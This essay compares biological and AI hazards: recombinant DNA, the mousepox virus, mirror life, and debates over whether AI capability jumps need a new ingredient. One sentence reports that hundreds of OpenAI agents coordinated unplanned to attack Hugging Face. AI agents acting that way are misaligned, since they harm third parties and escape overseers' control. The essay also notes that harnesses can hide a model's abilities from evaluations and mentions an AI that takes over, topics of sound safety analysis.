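*The Asilomar Conference*, a case study of how scientists handled the risk, explains how the dispute began. In 1972, the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford University joined DNA from a virus that can cause cancer to DNA from *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. The natural next step was to put the combined DNA into living *E. coli*, but Berg held off after the scientist Bob Pollack raised concerns. The Scientist's *Another Asilomar?* describes the fear at the time that altered bacteria might transmit cancer.

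Berg then led a group that called for an international moratorium, as the journalist Eugene Russo recounts. In February 1975, scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions. Laboratories would match containment to the estimated risk and use bacteria too weak to survive outside the lab. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of US medical research, turned these precautions into detailed guidelines in 1976.

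*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) quotes the biologist Philippe Kourilsky, who asked how anyone could learn the real danger without experimenting and taking at least a little risk. Containment was a practical answer because it let people experiment while limiting the harm if something went wrong.

Bernard Davis, a bacteriologist at Harvard, thought bacteria must have already acquired a great many foreign genes in nature, because gut bacteria have lived among dying cells for millions of years and sometimes take up their DNA. He also argued that a stray gene usually makes a bacterium less competitive, and that causing disease takes many genes that work well together.

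A calculation with an invented rate of gene uptake shows how strong this argument could be. Each person carries roughly 40 trillion bacteria, so 8 billion people carry about 3 × 10²³. If one bacterium in a million billion took up a human gene each day, there would be about 300 million natural trials a day.

Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist at the California Institute of Technology, held that evolution had kept bacteria and more complex organisms genetically apart, and that joining their genes was new. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff shared this worry and added that nobody can call back a new form of life once it has spread. Even Stanley Cohen, one of the inventors of the technique, wrote in *The Manipulation of Genes* that natural barriers normally stop unrelated organisms from exchanging genes, though he said people still understood these barriers poorly.

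Davis turned out to be right that such exchanges happen. Berg (1995) says the concern about crossing species barriers largely disappeared once biologists found that genes also cross them in nature. So the dimension Sinsheimer thought was untried had already been tried in nature, much as natural reactors had already varied the share of uranium-235.

But natural trials are only partly comparable with laboratory ones. A gene that a bacterium picks up by chance usually doesn't work in its new host, whereas researchers choose a gene for what it does and make sure it works. Davis's argument is therefore better evidence that a random gene won't cause an accident than that a deliberately chosen combination won't cause harm.

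### What fifty years of experiments show

Thirty years later, Berg wrote in an essay on the Nobel Prize website that hundreds of millions of experiments with the technology had produced no documented hazard to public health. The technique has since become even more routine. Some people suspect that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a laboratory that had modified it, but nobody has established this.

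If "hundreds of millions" means 300 million, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 in 100 million on the risk from each experiment. That is very good evidence that the worst fears of 1974 were wrong about ordinary genetic engineering. But laboratories were running about 10 million experiments a year, so a risk at that upper bound would still cause one public hazard every ten years on average.

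The bound also applies only to the kinds of experiment people chose to do. Safety rules steered researchers away from the experiments that looked most dangerous, and many of the others repeated familiar procedures in the same weakened bacteria. Like the glassmakers' firings of sand, these repeated experiments count as far fewer independent trials than the number performed.

The safety record can also miss dangerous results that stay inside the laboratory. In 2001, an Australian team reported that it had used recombinant DNA to make an unexpectedly lethal virus. The experiment counts as a safe trial because no member of the public was harmed.

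### The mousepox result

The Australian researchers wanted to control mice, a major pest there, with an infectious contraceptive. They started with mousepox, a virus already familiar to biologists, and added a gene for a signal that mice use to regulate their immune systems. Instead of making the mice infertile, the altered virus killed mice that were genetically resistant to mousepox, and even many that had been immunised against it.

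This looks like a recombination. As with the bucket of cleaning products, nearly all the harm came from the interaction, since resistant mice usually survive the ordinary virus and every mouse already has the gene. The classification isn't perfect, because infected cells may have made more of the signal than a mouse ever does, which would be a range extension inside the animal. It is still one of the clearest cases of familiar parts producing a much worse result together than they do separately.

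According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0*, the researchers' proposal mentioned that the virus might suppress the immune system and kill the mice. They considered this unlikely because the mice were genetically resistant. The proposal went to two safety committees, one at the research organisation and one advising the Australian government.

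The researchers thought these mice would probably survive mousepox because they had survived it before. But the mice had resisted it with working immune systems, and the new gene changed how those systems responded. Anyone who knew what the gene's signal did had reason to doubt that the mice would still be resistant, but not enough information to predict how many would die.

The experiment drew much more attention after the anthrax letter attacks in the United States in October 2001. The Federation of American Scientists describes accusations that the experiment had given terrorists a way to overcome smallpox vaccines. CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, calls it perhaps the most famous example of research with potentially destructive consequences.

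The result is narrower than this reputation suggests. Mousepox doesn't infect people, and viruses differ in how they deal with immune systems. Laboratory mice from one strain are also nearly identical genetically, so they tend to share weaknesses, while people vary much more. The experiment showed that a change to a virus can defeat existing immunity in at least one species. That is a good reason to look for the same problem elsewhere, but we can't infer from it how likely the problem is in humans.

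### Rating a construct by its parts

Biosafety rules have to rate organisms that nobody has made before. The NIH sorts microbes into four Risk Groups. Those in Group 1 are not known to make healthy adults ill, while those in Group 4 cause serious disease that usually has no treatment. NIH (2024) tells researchers to start with the Risk Group of the parent organism. If the genes come from several sources, it suggests first considering the highest Risk Group among those sources, then what the genes do.

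If researchers stopped after the first step, the rating would be

rating = max(*r*₁, *r*₂, ..., *r*ₙ),

where each *r* is the Risk Group of one source. A construct made entirely of Risk Group 1 parts would always come out as 1, so this formula assumes there are no harmful interactions. The guidelines explicitly reject that assumption. They warn that a combination's risk "could be higher than that of the contributing organisms or sequences", and suggest stricter containment where the parts may reinforce each other.

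The philosopher George Khushf argues in *Why Clarification of Ethical and Legal Challenges Associated with Emerging Technologies* that this still leaves a gap. He considers microbes engineered to make useful chemicals. All of the parts can come from harmless organisms, but the finished microbe may make a chemical that is toxic in large amounts. Under the rules, a committee is supposed to look for new traits that come from the combination, but according to Khushf the rules don't specify which traits matter. He reports that in practice researchers set the safety level by looking at the parent organism and the parts.

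His example shows why a committee has to judge the combined trait. No single part makes the chemical, so a list of parts can't show how much the organism will produce. Even the chemical may be safe at the usual dose, so the committee has to ask what the whole organism does, how much of the chemical it makes, and where it might end up.

Khushf also worries about software that lets less experienced people design such microbes. A senior researcher may notice that the product is toxic, but a beginner who follows a rule about parts may not.

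Two American policies from 2026 treat this problem very differently. In August, NIH (2026) proposed a policy that would let one or a few committee members approve certain experiments on behalf of the whole committee. These include work with modified Risk Group 1 organisms and some work with genes considered low-risk. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) set a 19 October deadline for responses.

Lighter review is reasonable because many such experiments have been harmless and committees have limited time. But it makes reviewers rely more on the parts list in cases where every part looks safe. A reviewer would still need to ask whether the combination is dangerous, and fewer people would notice if they forgot.

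*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, restricts research according to its possible outcomes. It bars federal funding for research that is meant to make a biological agent more dangerous in certain ways, or has a substantial risk of doing so, if the consequences for society could be serious. The listed outcomes include making immunisation less effective. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens.

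An outcome rule is better suited to surprises like the mousepox result, but somebody has to predict the outcome. The mousepox researchers foresaw the outcome that occurred but thought it was unlikely. The new policy partly addresses this problem by sending borderline proposals to independent reviewers. It also requires researchers to stop immediately and report within 24 hours if their work may have produced a prohibited result.

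### What handedness means for a living thing

Mirror life is a more radical proposal than any of these combinations. It would be an organism whose molecules are all mirror images of those in known life, which builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed units. This handedness, or *chirality*, matters because many biological molecules work by fitting together, and a molecule of the opposite handedness may not fit, just as a left glove doesn't fit a right hand.

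Evolution very probably can't turn ordinary life into mirror life. A protein with 100 amino acids, each of which could be left- or right-handed, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and only one is the complete mirror image. A protein with a random mixture of left- and right-handed amino acids usually won't fold into a working shape, so natural selection has nothing to favour along the way. The cell's molecules would also all have to change together, since they have to fit each other.

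The mirror image of a bacterium should work just as well as the original in a mirror-image world, because chemistry is almost exactly the same in a mirror. The important question is what it would do in ours. By the same symmetry,

outcome(mirror bacterium, ordinary body) = outcome(ordinary bacterium, mirror body).

Nobody has observed either side of this equation. Physics tells us that the two cases match, but not whether the patient survives.

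Mirror life has no known example in nature, and biologists have a good explanation for its absence. This makes it the best candidate for an untried dimension of design. Unlike isotopic purity in 1900, people could also list this dimension in advance, because chemists have known about molecular handedness since Louis Pasteur discovered it in the nineteenth century.

Mirror life could still be classed as either a recombination of known parts or an untried dimension. Chemists have made mirror-image proteins, and some bacteria already use right-handed amino acids in their cell walls. If we treat the handedness of each molecule as a separate on/off setting, mirror life recombines settings that people or nature have tried one at a time, and it is an untried dimension only if we describe the organism as a whole. Under either description, we can infer little about the safety of a living cell that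 can multiply from the safety of a single mirror protein.

### The warning of December 2024

Adamala, Agashe and colleagues recommended in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (*Science*, 2024) that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence showed that they wouldn't be extremely dangerous. The 38 scientists included people who had hoped to make mirror bacteria, and most of the group had at first doubted that the risks were serious. They thought the ability to make mirror organisms was at least ten years away. Glickstein gives a range of 10 to 30 years in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026).

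Their argument is that immune systems may not recognise mirror bacteria. Many immune molecules work by fitting the shapes of other molecules, and a mirror-image shape may not fit. The body also cuts up foreign proteins and displays the pieces to immune cells, but experiments show that mirror proteins resist this cutting and don't reliably trigger antibodies. A mirror bacterium might therefore survive in tissues where an ordinary one would soon die.

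A mirror bacterium wouldn't need any special means of attack. Bacteria often get into the body through small breaks in the skin or gut, and the immune system normally removes them. If it couldn't remove mirror bacteria, they could multiply unchecked. *Microbial Primer* argues that even a mirror bacterium without toxins would be extremely dangerous for this reason.

Adamala and colleagues also expect mirror bacteria to have fewer enemies in soil and water. The viruses that attack ordinary bacteria couldn't infect them, and many predators might be unable to digest them. Animals and plants have related defences, so the group couldn't rule out lethal infections in a large share of species. They don't think drugs or resistant crops would be enough, because nobody could protect whole ecosystems.

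The same facts had once made mirror life look safe. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* recounts how the journalist Ed Regis and the geneticist George Church, in their book *Regenesis*, presented it as a contained system that wouldn't affect other life, reasoning that mirror organisms and ordinary ones would hardly interact. Adamala and colleagues, with Church among them, reached the opposite conclusion, because an immune system can't stop organisms that don't interact with it. Understanding the mechanism correctly wasn't enough, since people also had to ask which interactions keep us safe.

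### How strong are the doubts?

The forum post *biological risk from the mirror world* points out that mirror life has never existed, so its danger is still a prediction. Critics have disputed several steps in the reasoning behind that prediction.

The immune system may offer more protection than the warning suggests. In *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2026) note that animals can make antibodies against some natural bacterial coats built from right-handed amino acids. But this response gets no help from the immune cells that respond to protein fragments, and they don't think anyone should rely on it for survival.

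Mirror bacteria could also be bad at infecting us. kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни* reports that, according to British government advisers, the reversed structure might help a bacterium hide but also hinder some ways of infecting ordinary cells. This objection is strongest for microbes that have to attach to particular molecules or enter cells, and weaker for one that grows in a wound.

Food is another possible obstacle. Developments Today's *New modeling work does not end the argument over mirror life* describes a modelling study which argues that mirror organisms would struggle to find enough mirror-image sugars and amino acids in the wild. Adamala and colleagues had already responded to this concern, arguing that some nutrients have no handedness and that many environments, including the inside of animals, contain enough of them for common bacteria to grow. The supply of these nutrients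 would be worth measuring more carefully, because slower growth could cause a population to die out instead of spreading.

Imperiale and Casadevall raise the possibility that mirror microbes already exist. Most microbes don't grow in standard laboratory conditions, and some could be mirror organisms that nobody has recognised. If so, the rest of life may already cope with them. Imperiale and Casadevall have no evidence for this, and they conclude that the risks of making mirror organisms far outweigh the benefits.

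In *Mirror Life*, a researcher called Zhu raises a different objection, comparing stopping the work now to banning alternating current before electrification. Mirror molecules break down slowly in the body, which could make them useful as drugs. This is a good argument against banning mirror molecules, but Adamala and colleagues don't propose that. They want that research to continue, but they don't want anyone to make a mirror organism or the components that would bring people close to making one.

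We can use made-up numbers to see how much these doubts reduce the risk. Suppose that a mirror bacterium escapes, and that a disaster then requires it to find enough food, evade immune systems and spread widely. If each has a 30 per cent chance and they are independent, the chance of all three is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7 per cent.

Even if the disaster would kill one person in ten, the expected toll is about 22 million deaths for each escape. The three conditions probably aren't independent, because a bacterium that ordinary immune molecules can't recognise may also be indigestible to ordinary predators. The chance of all three could therefore be higher than 2.7 per cent. The doubts are reasonable, but they would have to be much stronger to make an escape acceptable.

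### Policy before the first experiment

*Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* lists several early responses. Britain's Government Office for Science convened an expert meeting in January 2025, and the US Congressional Research Service published a briefing that month. Scientists met in Paris in June and in Manchester in September. Germany's Central Commission for Biological Safety endorsed the recommendations of Adamala and colleagues in September. According to the record of the January meeting, "We won't understand many risks associated with mirror life unless it comes into being."

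Mirror life differs most from recombinant DNA in how well it could be contained. The Asilomar scientists could start with weak bacteria in closed laboratories and relax the rules as evidence accumulated. Adamala and colleagues don't think that would work for mirror bacteria, because laboratories have accidents and somebody could later remove any built-in weakness. The research organisation RAND warns, in a strategy summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, that containment might already be impossible after the first successful experiment.

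Researchers can still test parts of the argument without making an organism, for example by studying how immune systems respond to individual mirror molecules. If those responses were strong, the case for a ban would be weaker. Weak responses wouldn't prove that a whole bacterium was dangerous, but they would remove one reason to think it was safe.

The US policy of July 2026 bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms. The ban appears in a footnote, under research that increases the harm from a biological agent. That is an odd place for an organism that doesn't yet exist, and it shows how hard it is to cover an untried dimension of design with a general list of outcomes. The policy covers only federally supported research, and it states that stopping privately funded work would take new legislation.

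Other governments have done less. Parker, Crawford and colleagues wrote in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (31 July 2026) that governments had not yet set out policy responses, although the White House had released the new funding rule three days earlier. kz24.news reports that the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers also issued a warning in 2026, and that experts met in Singapore on 28 September to discuss the science and possible regulation.

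### Seeing the hazard in advance

| Case | Did the parts look dangerous? | Did theory point to a danger? | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA in general | Some did, such as DNA from a cancer virus | Experts disagreed | No documented harm to the public |
| Mousepox | Not to resistant mice | Yes, but the researchers thought it was unlikely | The altered virus killed the mice |
| Chemical-making microbes | No | Yes, if someone asks what the whole organism makes | Khushf describes a possible harm, not an accident |
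| Mirror bacteria | No, and some mirror molecules may be useful drugs | Yes, though experts first read the theory as reassuring | Nobody has made one |

Skeptics of the warning about mirror life can fairly point out that theoretical fears about recombinant DNA mostly did not come true. But Davis's reassurance about recombinant DNA depended on a testable claim, that distant species exchange genes in nature, and biologists looked for such exchange and found it.

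The equivalent check for mirror life would be to search for mirror microbes that already live among us, as Imperiale and Casadevall suggest. If these microbes resembled the bacteria people might build, finding them would be much better evidence of safety than another billion ordinary genetic experiments. Finding none would fit what Adamala and colleagues expect, but it wouldn't tell us what a mirror bacterium would do.

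## Whether a jump in AI capability needs a new ingredient

AI researchers disagree about whether a jump in capability would need an untried dimension of design, whereas biologists at least agree on what mirror life would change. Some AI researchers think a jump would require an ingredient that today's language models lack. Others expect bigger and better-trained versions of these models to be enough, or think general ability could come from connecting many limited systems.

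### The human–chimpanzee argument

The case for a missing ingredient starts with evolution. Humans and chimpanzees are close relatives, but only humans build spaceships. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks human ancestors crossed a threshold to a deeper kind of thinking, and he expects AI to cross one too. While debating Ngo in another conversation from late 2021, he said he had specific ideas about how to build AGI that went beyond "Stack More Layers", his name for enlarging existing networks. He wouldn't say what they were, because a correct theory would help people build something dangerous. Withholding the ideas may be responsible, but nobody else can check the ingredient he has in mind.

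Richard Ngo thinks human abilities rose sharply in large part because people began passing on what they knew, and he doesn't expect a similar shift when people train AI. If humans had been able to copy the culture of another intelligent species, he says, they would have developed more gradually. AI systems can copy human culture, and people can do whatever the systems can't yet do. Yudkowsky answered that complicated histories tend to have odd thresholds, so we should expect AI's history to have some too.

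Culture could matter so much because small differences in how well people pass on a technique compound over generations. Suppose that each person who knows a technique passes it on to *k* people in the next generation, on average. After 50 generations, the number of people who know it falls to about 0.5 per cent of the original if *k* is 0.9, but grows to about 117 times the original if *k* is 1.1. A slightly better learner could therefore start accumulating knowledge where its ancestors kept losing it, without any new kind of thinking. This weakens the argument for a missing ingredient, but it also supports Yudkowsky's point about thresholds.

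Paul Christiano sees mostly a difference of degree. His best guess is that humans are clever enough to transform their own abilities over a few hundred thousand years, about as long as evolution was taking to improve their thinking noticeably. A cleverer successor would have overtaken a slower species. All of these accounts fit the facts, and we can't test them on a second case because general intelligence has produced a civilisation only once.

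### A learning algorithm nobody has found

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes a more detailed case in *Foom & Doom 1: Brain in a Box in a Basement* (2025). ("Foom" is slang for a very fast rise to superintelligence.) He points out that the instructions for building a brain have to fit into a fairly small genome, and that little evolution separates us from chimpanzees. Yet one brain design has produced farming, science and rockets. He concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", a learning algorithm that language models don't have and that nobody has worked out yet.

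Byrnes thinks that once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take between zero and 30 person-years of further research, and at most about two calendar years. He also guesses that something like a single gaming graphics card would be enough to train a human-level system.

Such an algorithm would be an untried dimension for engineers. But if Byrnes is right, brains have been running it for a long time, much as nuclear reactors occurred naturally at Oklo. Those brains are limited by the size of the skull and the speed of nerve cells, and a finished brain can't be copied. Byrnes expects the AI version to be bigger, faster and easy to copy, so we can't infer much from living with other people about what happens when somebody runs the algorithm that far beyond those limits.

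One objection is that if an algorithm this powerful existed, someone would have found it already. Byrnes concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare where there is a lot of money to be made, but he mentions wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin as ideas that people could have had years earlier. A reader of his post raises the harder objection that several network designs now match the transformer, the standard design for language models, without doing much better. That suggests that the choice of algorithm matters less than the amount of computing.

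The estimate of 30 person-years seems the weakest step. Byrnes supports it with AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Reaching the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, and going far beyond it took very little more. But board games have fixed rules and a clear winner. One critic replies that language models also have a simple core, which fits into a short guide, yet still took years of research to reach their current level. People might also combine the new algorithm with language models, which would make its arrival less abrupt.

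Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, also thinks a new ingredient is needed. Alliancy reported in September 2026 that he doesn't see language models as a viable path to human-level intelligence. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that LeCun still thinks the first AGI may use deep learning, the broader method behind language models. LeCun's new ingredient could therefore be a smaller change than Byrnes's.

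Alexander uses a rule of thumb called Lindy's law to ask how soon a new ingredient might arrive. If the last breakthrough of a given size was *a* years ago, then

chance that the next one takes longer than *t* years = *a* / (*a* + *t*).

The transformer is nine years old. Extrapolating from its age gives an even chance of an equally important breakthrough within nine years, and a 25 per cent chance within three. This estimate is very crude, because it uses only the date of the last breakthrough and depends on a judgement about which breakthroughs count.

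Alexander also argues that a new ingredient needn't cause a jump. AI companies have little reason to risk a new approach while the old one keeps improving. If it stopped improving, he expects they would try the alternatives they already have, and progress would continue from roughly where it stopped. People who think language models won't lead to AGI can therefore still expect fairly smooth progress towards it.

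### Smooth improvement from existing systems

Christiano argues that scale and refinement are enough. In 2021 he went so far as to claim that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would improve itself to superintelligence after about five person-years of engineering. His point was about speed, since he thought the self-improvement might take billions of years, mostly of trial and error, even with a billion copies running on computers that never broke.

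Christiano guessed that a model twice as large would need perhaps 25 to 50 per cent as much computing. Suppose GPT-3 would take a billion years, and that the time falls in proportion to the computing needed. If each doubling in size halves the time, getting down to one year takes 30 doublings, or a model about a billion times as large as GPT-3. If each doubling cuts the time to a quarter, it takes 15 doublings, or a model about 33,000 times as large. Christiano didn't extend his guess this far, and better methods would reduce the increase in size required. But the example shows that smooth progress isn't necessarily slow, since a smooth curve can run from a billion years to one.

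Christiano admits that GPT-3 couldn't repair computers when they break. He thinks the important threshold is the point at which AI improves itself faster than human civilisation improves it. He expects people to see this coming, because slightly weaker systems will already be doing much of the same work slightly more slowly.

### A patchwork of limited systems

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a third route, "patchwork AGI", in which no single system is generally intelligent but a network of them is. One example is a financial report produced by four AI agents, none of which could write it alone. The first agent divides up the job, the second finds the news and company filings, the third extracts the figures and the fourth runs the analysis.

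This is a recombination in the strict sense, and Tomašev and colleagues think it could happen gradually, as skills accumulate across the network, or suddenly, if somebody introduced a better orchestrator, the program that decides which agent does what. The jump could be sudden because a better orchestrator would make every agent already in the network more useful at once.

Shared standards for communication could have a similar effect. Connecting every pair of 100 agents separately takes 4,950 connections. With a common standard, developers need to build only 100 adapters, one for each agent. No individual agent becomes more capable, but many combinations that were too much work to build become practical.

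A network like this might also become generally capable before anyone noticed, because developers usually test one system at a time. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that routinely solve tasks none of their members can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. This test is sensible but would be hard to run on agents that belong to many companies. Agents can also coordinate without anyone planning it. According to the evaluation group METR, hundreds of OpenAI's agents did so when they attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

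### Can language models combine the skills they have?

The patchwork view depends on skills adding up when somebody combines them. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023), Arora and Goyal argued that a single model that gets better at individual language skills should also get better at using several at once, even in combinations that never appeared in its training text. Arora, Goyal and others then built a test called Skill-Mix, in which a model has to write a short text using several randomly chosen skills. Five skills can be chosen from a list of 100 in about 75 million ways, so a model that does well on random choices probably isn't copying examples it has seen.

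Writing a paragraph is a fairly forgiving task, though. Later experiments use problems with a single right answer. Many of these experiments study reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and developers reward the successful ones.

*OMEGA* (2025) tested three abilities in mathematics that correspond roughly to range extension, recombination and an untried dimension. After reinforcement learning on separate skills, models often scored above 69 per cent on each, but in almost all cases they failed when a problem needed two skills together. Their accuracy on problems that needed a new kind of strategy stayed near zero in most settings.

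*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) got much better results for recombination. Its models learned to write programs that simulate objects and boxes, with features such as rotation and gravity. After training on one feature at a time, they solved 60 to 70 per cent of problems with combinations they had never seen, compared with almost none before. The suggested explanation is that pieces of a simulation fit together easily, while the maths problems required the model to invent new steps to connect its skills. Here too, the models solved almost no problems that involved qualitatively new behaviour.

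Combining skills seems to be partly a separate skill. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on operations such as inserting an item into a list. Models that practised only single operations often improved on those but gained little on sequences. Models that practised sequences improved a lot on sequences and did about as well as the others on single operations. The gap was widest for problems that split into branches and later merge. On these, the models trained on single operations stayed near-perfect at those operations but soon fell almost to zero on the whole problem.

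One reason is that errors accumulate. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and any error ruins the answer, its chance of completing *n* steps is *p*ⁿ.

| Chance of getting one step right | 30 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 74% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 90% |

If an AI system's success rate on each step rises from 95 to 99.9 per cent, its chance of completing 100 steps without an error rises from under 1 per cent to about 90 per cent. Tests of single steps would show only the small improvement, so a smooth trend in one measure can be a jump in another. This is good support for the view that refinement can be enough to produce a jump in capability.

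Models may also need some initial ability at a task before reinforcement learning can help. In an experiment from *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), models had to apply four changes in a row to a string of text. Reinforcement learning alone left them below 3 per cent accuracy, because they hardly ever produced a correct answer to reward. As with the combination lock, trial and error needs partial successes to build on. Models that first studied examples of combined changes reached 40 to 48 per cent, and reinforcement learning then raised this to between 50 and 61 per cent.

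Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, studied what reinforcement learning adds to what a model already knows. They taught three versions of a small model to solve disguised arithmetic problems. One worked forwards from the start, one worked backwards from the answer, and one chose between the two methods at random. All three got about 80 per cent of short problems right. After reinforcement learning on longer problems, the forwards-only model levelled off at about 60 per cent and the backwards-only model at about 50. The model that knew both methods reached at least 95 per cent, mainly because it learned which method suited which problem. The researchers saw no new methods appear.

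Other experiments give slightly more support to recombination. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The models learned to solve problems with more numbers and with arrangements of steps absent from their training, although some lopsided arrangements remained hard. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) found that reinforcement learning made models considerably better at combining text operations to various depths, using components learned in earlier training.

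So small models can often recombine what they know, especially after practising combinations, but they rarely find an entirely new strategy. These results are decent evidence about how the training method works but weak evidence about the limits of the largest systems, because most of the experiments used artificial tasks and models with only a few billion parameters (adjustable numbers). A strategy that is new to a small model may be familiar to a model trained on far more text.

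### Were reasoning models a new ingredient?

The reasoning model is the best real example of a possible new ingredient. In September 2024, OpenAI released an early version of o1, a language model that works through a problem at length before it answers. Researchers already knew that models did better when they wrote out their steps, and had used reinforcement learning to turn language models into chatbots. OpenAI combined the two by rewarding chains of reasoning that led to good answers.

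That sounds like a recombination, but it also made the computing used after training more important. Developers had mostly improved language models by using more computing in training, while reasoning models also get better when they use more on each question. Alexander lists this as a landmark alongside the transformer, and someone who thinks jumps need an untried dimension could reasonably say this was such a dimension.

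The claim that computing time during use was a new ingredient is weaker than it looks, because people had varied it before. Chess programs have long played better when they have more time to search, and people could already ask a language model for many answers and pick the most common one. The change was more of an extension to the range of computing time, and training in step-by-step reasoning made the extra time worthwhile.

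People had also identified this dimension before they learned to exploit it, whereas nobody in 1900 could have listed isotopic purity. In their 2021 conversation, Ngo told Yudkowsky that it was hard to make neural networks use more computing while they ran. Yudkowsky answered that, for this reason, people would probably invent better versions before anyone reached general intelligence. He turned out to be right when o1 appeared three years later.

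The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it estimates that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. A September 2026 update puts the recent rate at about 14 points. The speed-up seems to have started some months before OpenAI released its reasoning model o1, though nobody can date a change of slope very exactly. Reasoning models may therefore explain much of the later pace, but probably not the initial increase.

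AI Impacts' formula for measuring jumps in years of past progress is useful here. On Epoch's index, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. At 15 points a year, the 17-point rise should take 1.13 years, and it took about 1.08. That is a jump of less than a month. We can also compare the whole rise since GPT-4, which scored 125.8 in March 2023, with the slower rate before April 2024, about 7.9 points a year:

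(167 − 125.8) / 7.9 − 3.5 ≈ 1.7 years.

AI Impacts counted only jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, so this falls far short. But that threshold is very high for a field that moves this fast. Here it would be at least 79 points, nearly twice the entire rise from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra. It seems fairer to say that progress sped up and then continued at the faster rate.

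### The same model with different parts around it

A language model runs inside a program called a *harness*, which controls what text the model sees, which tools it can use and what it remembers between steps. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports results on a set of interactive puzzles, all of which humans can solve. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness. The same day, the same model scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view.

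This is a very clean case of recombination, because the model didn't change. But most of the total gain since the foundation introduced the puzzles in March 2026 came from better models. The best leading model scored about 0.5 per cent at the start. Better models added about 62 points in six months, and the better harness then added 37.

Those 37 points may depend on having a strong model in the first place. By the formula used for the two cleaning products, the size of the interaction between model and harness is

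99.9 − 62.7 − *s* + 0.5 = 37.7 − *s*,

where *s* is the score that the best model of March would get with the new harness. If *s* were 1 per cent, nearly all of the harness's effect would be an interaction with the newer model. If *s* were about 38 per cent, there would be no interaction, and the old model had an ability that its harness was hiding. These possibilities matter for safety, because in the second case a test of the old model would have missed most of what it could do.

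Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) explain in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* why the parts around a model can matter so much. An ordinary harness shows the model everything that has happened so far. On a long task, this history becomes unlike anything in the model's training, and the model starts to make mistakes. A recursive harness instead keeps the material in a separate file. The model writes short programs that cut the file into pieces and send each piece to a fresh call of a language model.

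In one experiment, a model with 30 billion parameters was trained on short tasks and tested on versions between 2 and 64 times as long. With a recursive harness, its results on the long tasks closely followed its results on the short ones. Without a harness, the model often did better in training but much worse on the long tasks. The harness also helped the model apply its training to other subjects. For example, a model that had practised finding texts with a similar writing style got better at finding similar maths problems.

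Zhang and colleagues call the principle "locally in-distribution", which means that each call gives the model something it can already handle, even when the whole task is new. This is a problem for anyone who relies on the coverage argument, because a person who checked the calls one at a time would find only familiar requests, while the new ability would come from how the harness arranged them.

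But this works only if the task divides into familiar pieces. Zhang and colleagues found that other harnesses did poorly on tasks that required judging many pieces of text and that a simple program couldn't do. The recursive harness did better because the model could already judge each short piece reliably. Dividing up a problem won't be enough if solving it requires an idea that none of the pieces contains.

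### How the predictions have fared

Yudkowsky said in 2021 that GPT-3 was real evidence that AI was advancing faster than he had expected. But he still mostly doubted that a GPT-5 with the same architecture, more layers and more training would write correct scientific papers. AI systems have since become far more useful in mathematics and science than that prediction suggested. However, OpenAI also trained GPT-5 to reason, so it was more than GPT-3 with extra layers. Yudkowsky had also allowed that a system might learn something deep from many shallow pieces, and that exception makes it hard to say what result would count against his view.

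Ngo made a clearer prediction in the same conversation, that AI could do mathematics by shallow thinking, as it does Go, although this would take new techniques. The prediction looks right so far, but it isn't settled, because there is no agreed way to tell shallow thinking from deep thinking by looking at the answers.

Christiano expected progress to become less jumpy as the field grew, and advanced AI to come from a giant industry. Epoch's index and the size of the AI companies both fit this well. But scores on the ARC puzzles rose from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent in six months, which doesn't look smooth. He could fairly reply that scores on a single hard test often stay near zero and then rise sharply, for the reason given in the table of steps, while a broad average moves steadily. Whether the average is reassuring depends on whether the harm would come from general ability or from one particular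 skill.

Byrnes predicted that language models would never found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. Nobody has shown him wrong, but in 2025 he expected to find out quite soon whether they could. Smooth progress in language models isn't evidence against his view, because he expects a new kind of AI that will look irrelevant until shortly before it takes over. This makes his view about as hard to test as the claim that a dangerous recipe is waiting to be found.

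Tomašev and colleagues gave no date, and the harness results support only part of their view. GPT-6 Astra with better memory management is one very capable model with helpful software around it, not a network of weak ones. Proper support for patchwork AGI would require a group of limited agents that does well across many subjects in which each agent fails alone.

### Automated research as a search

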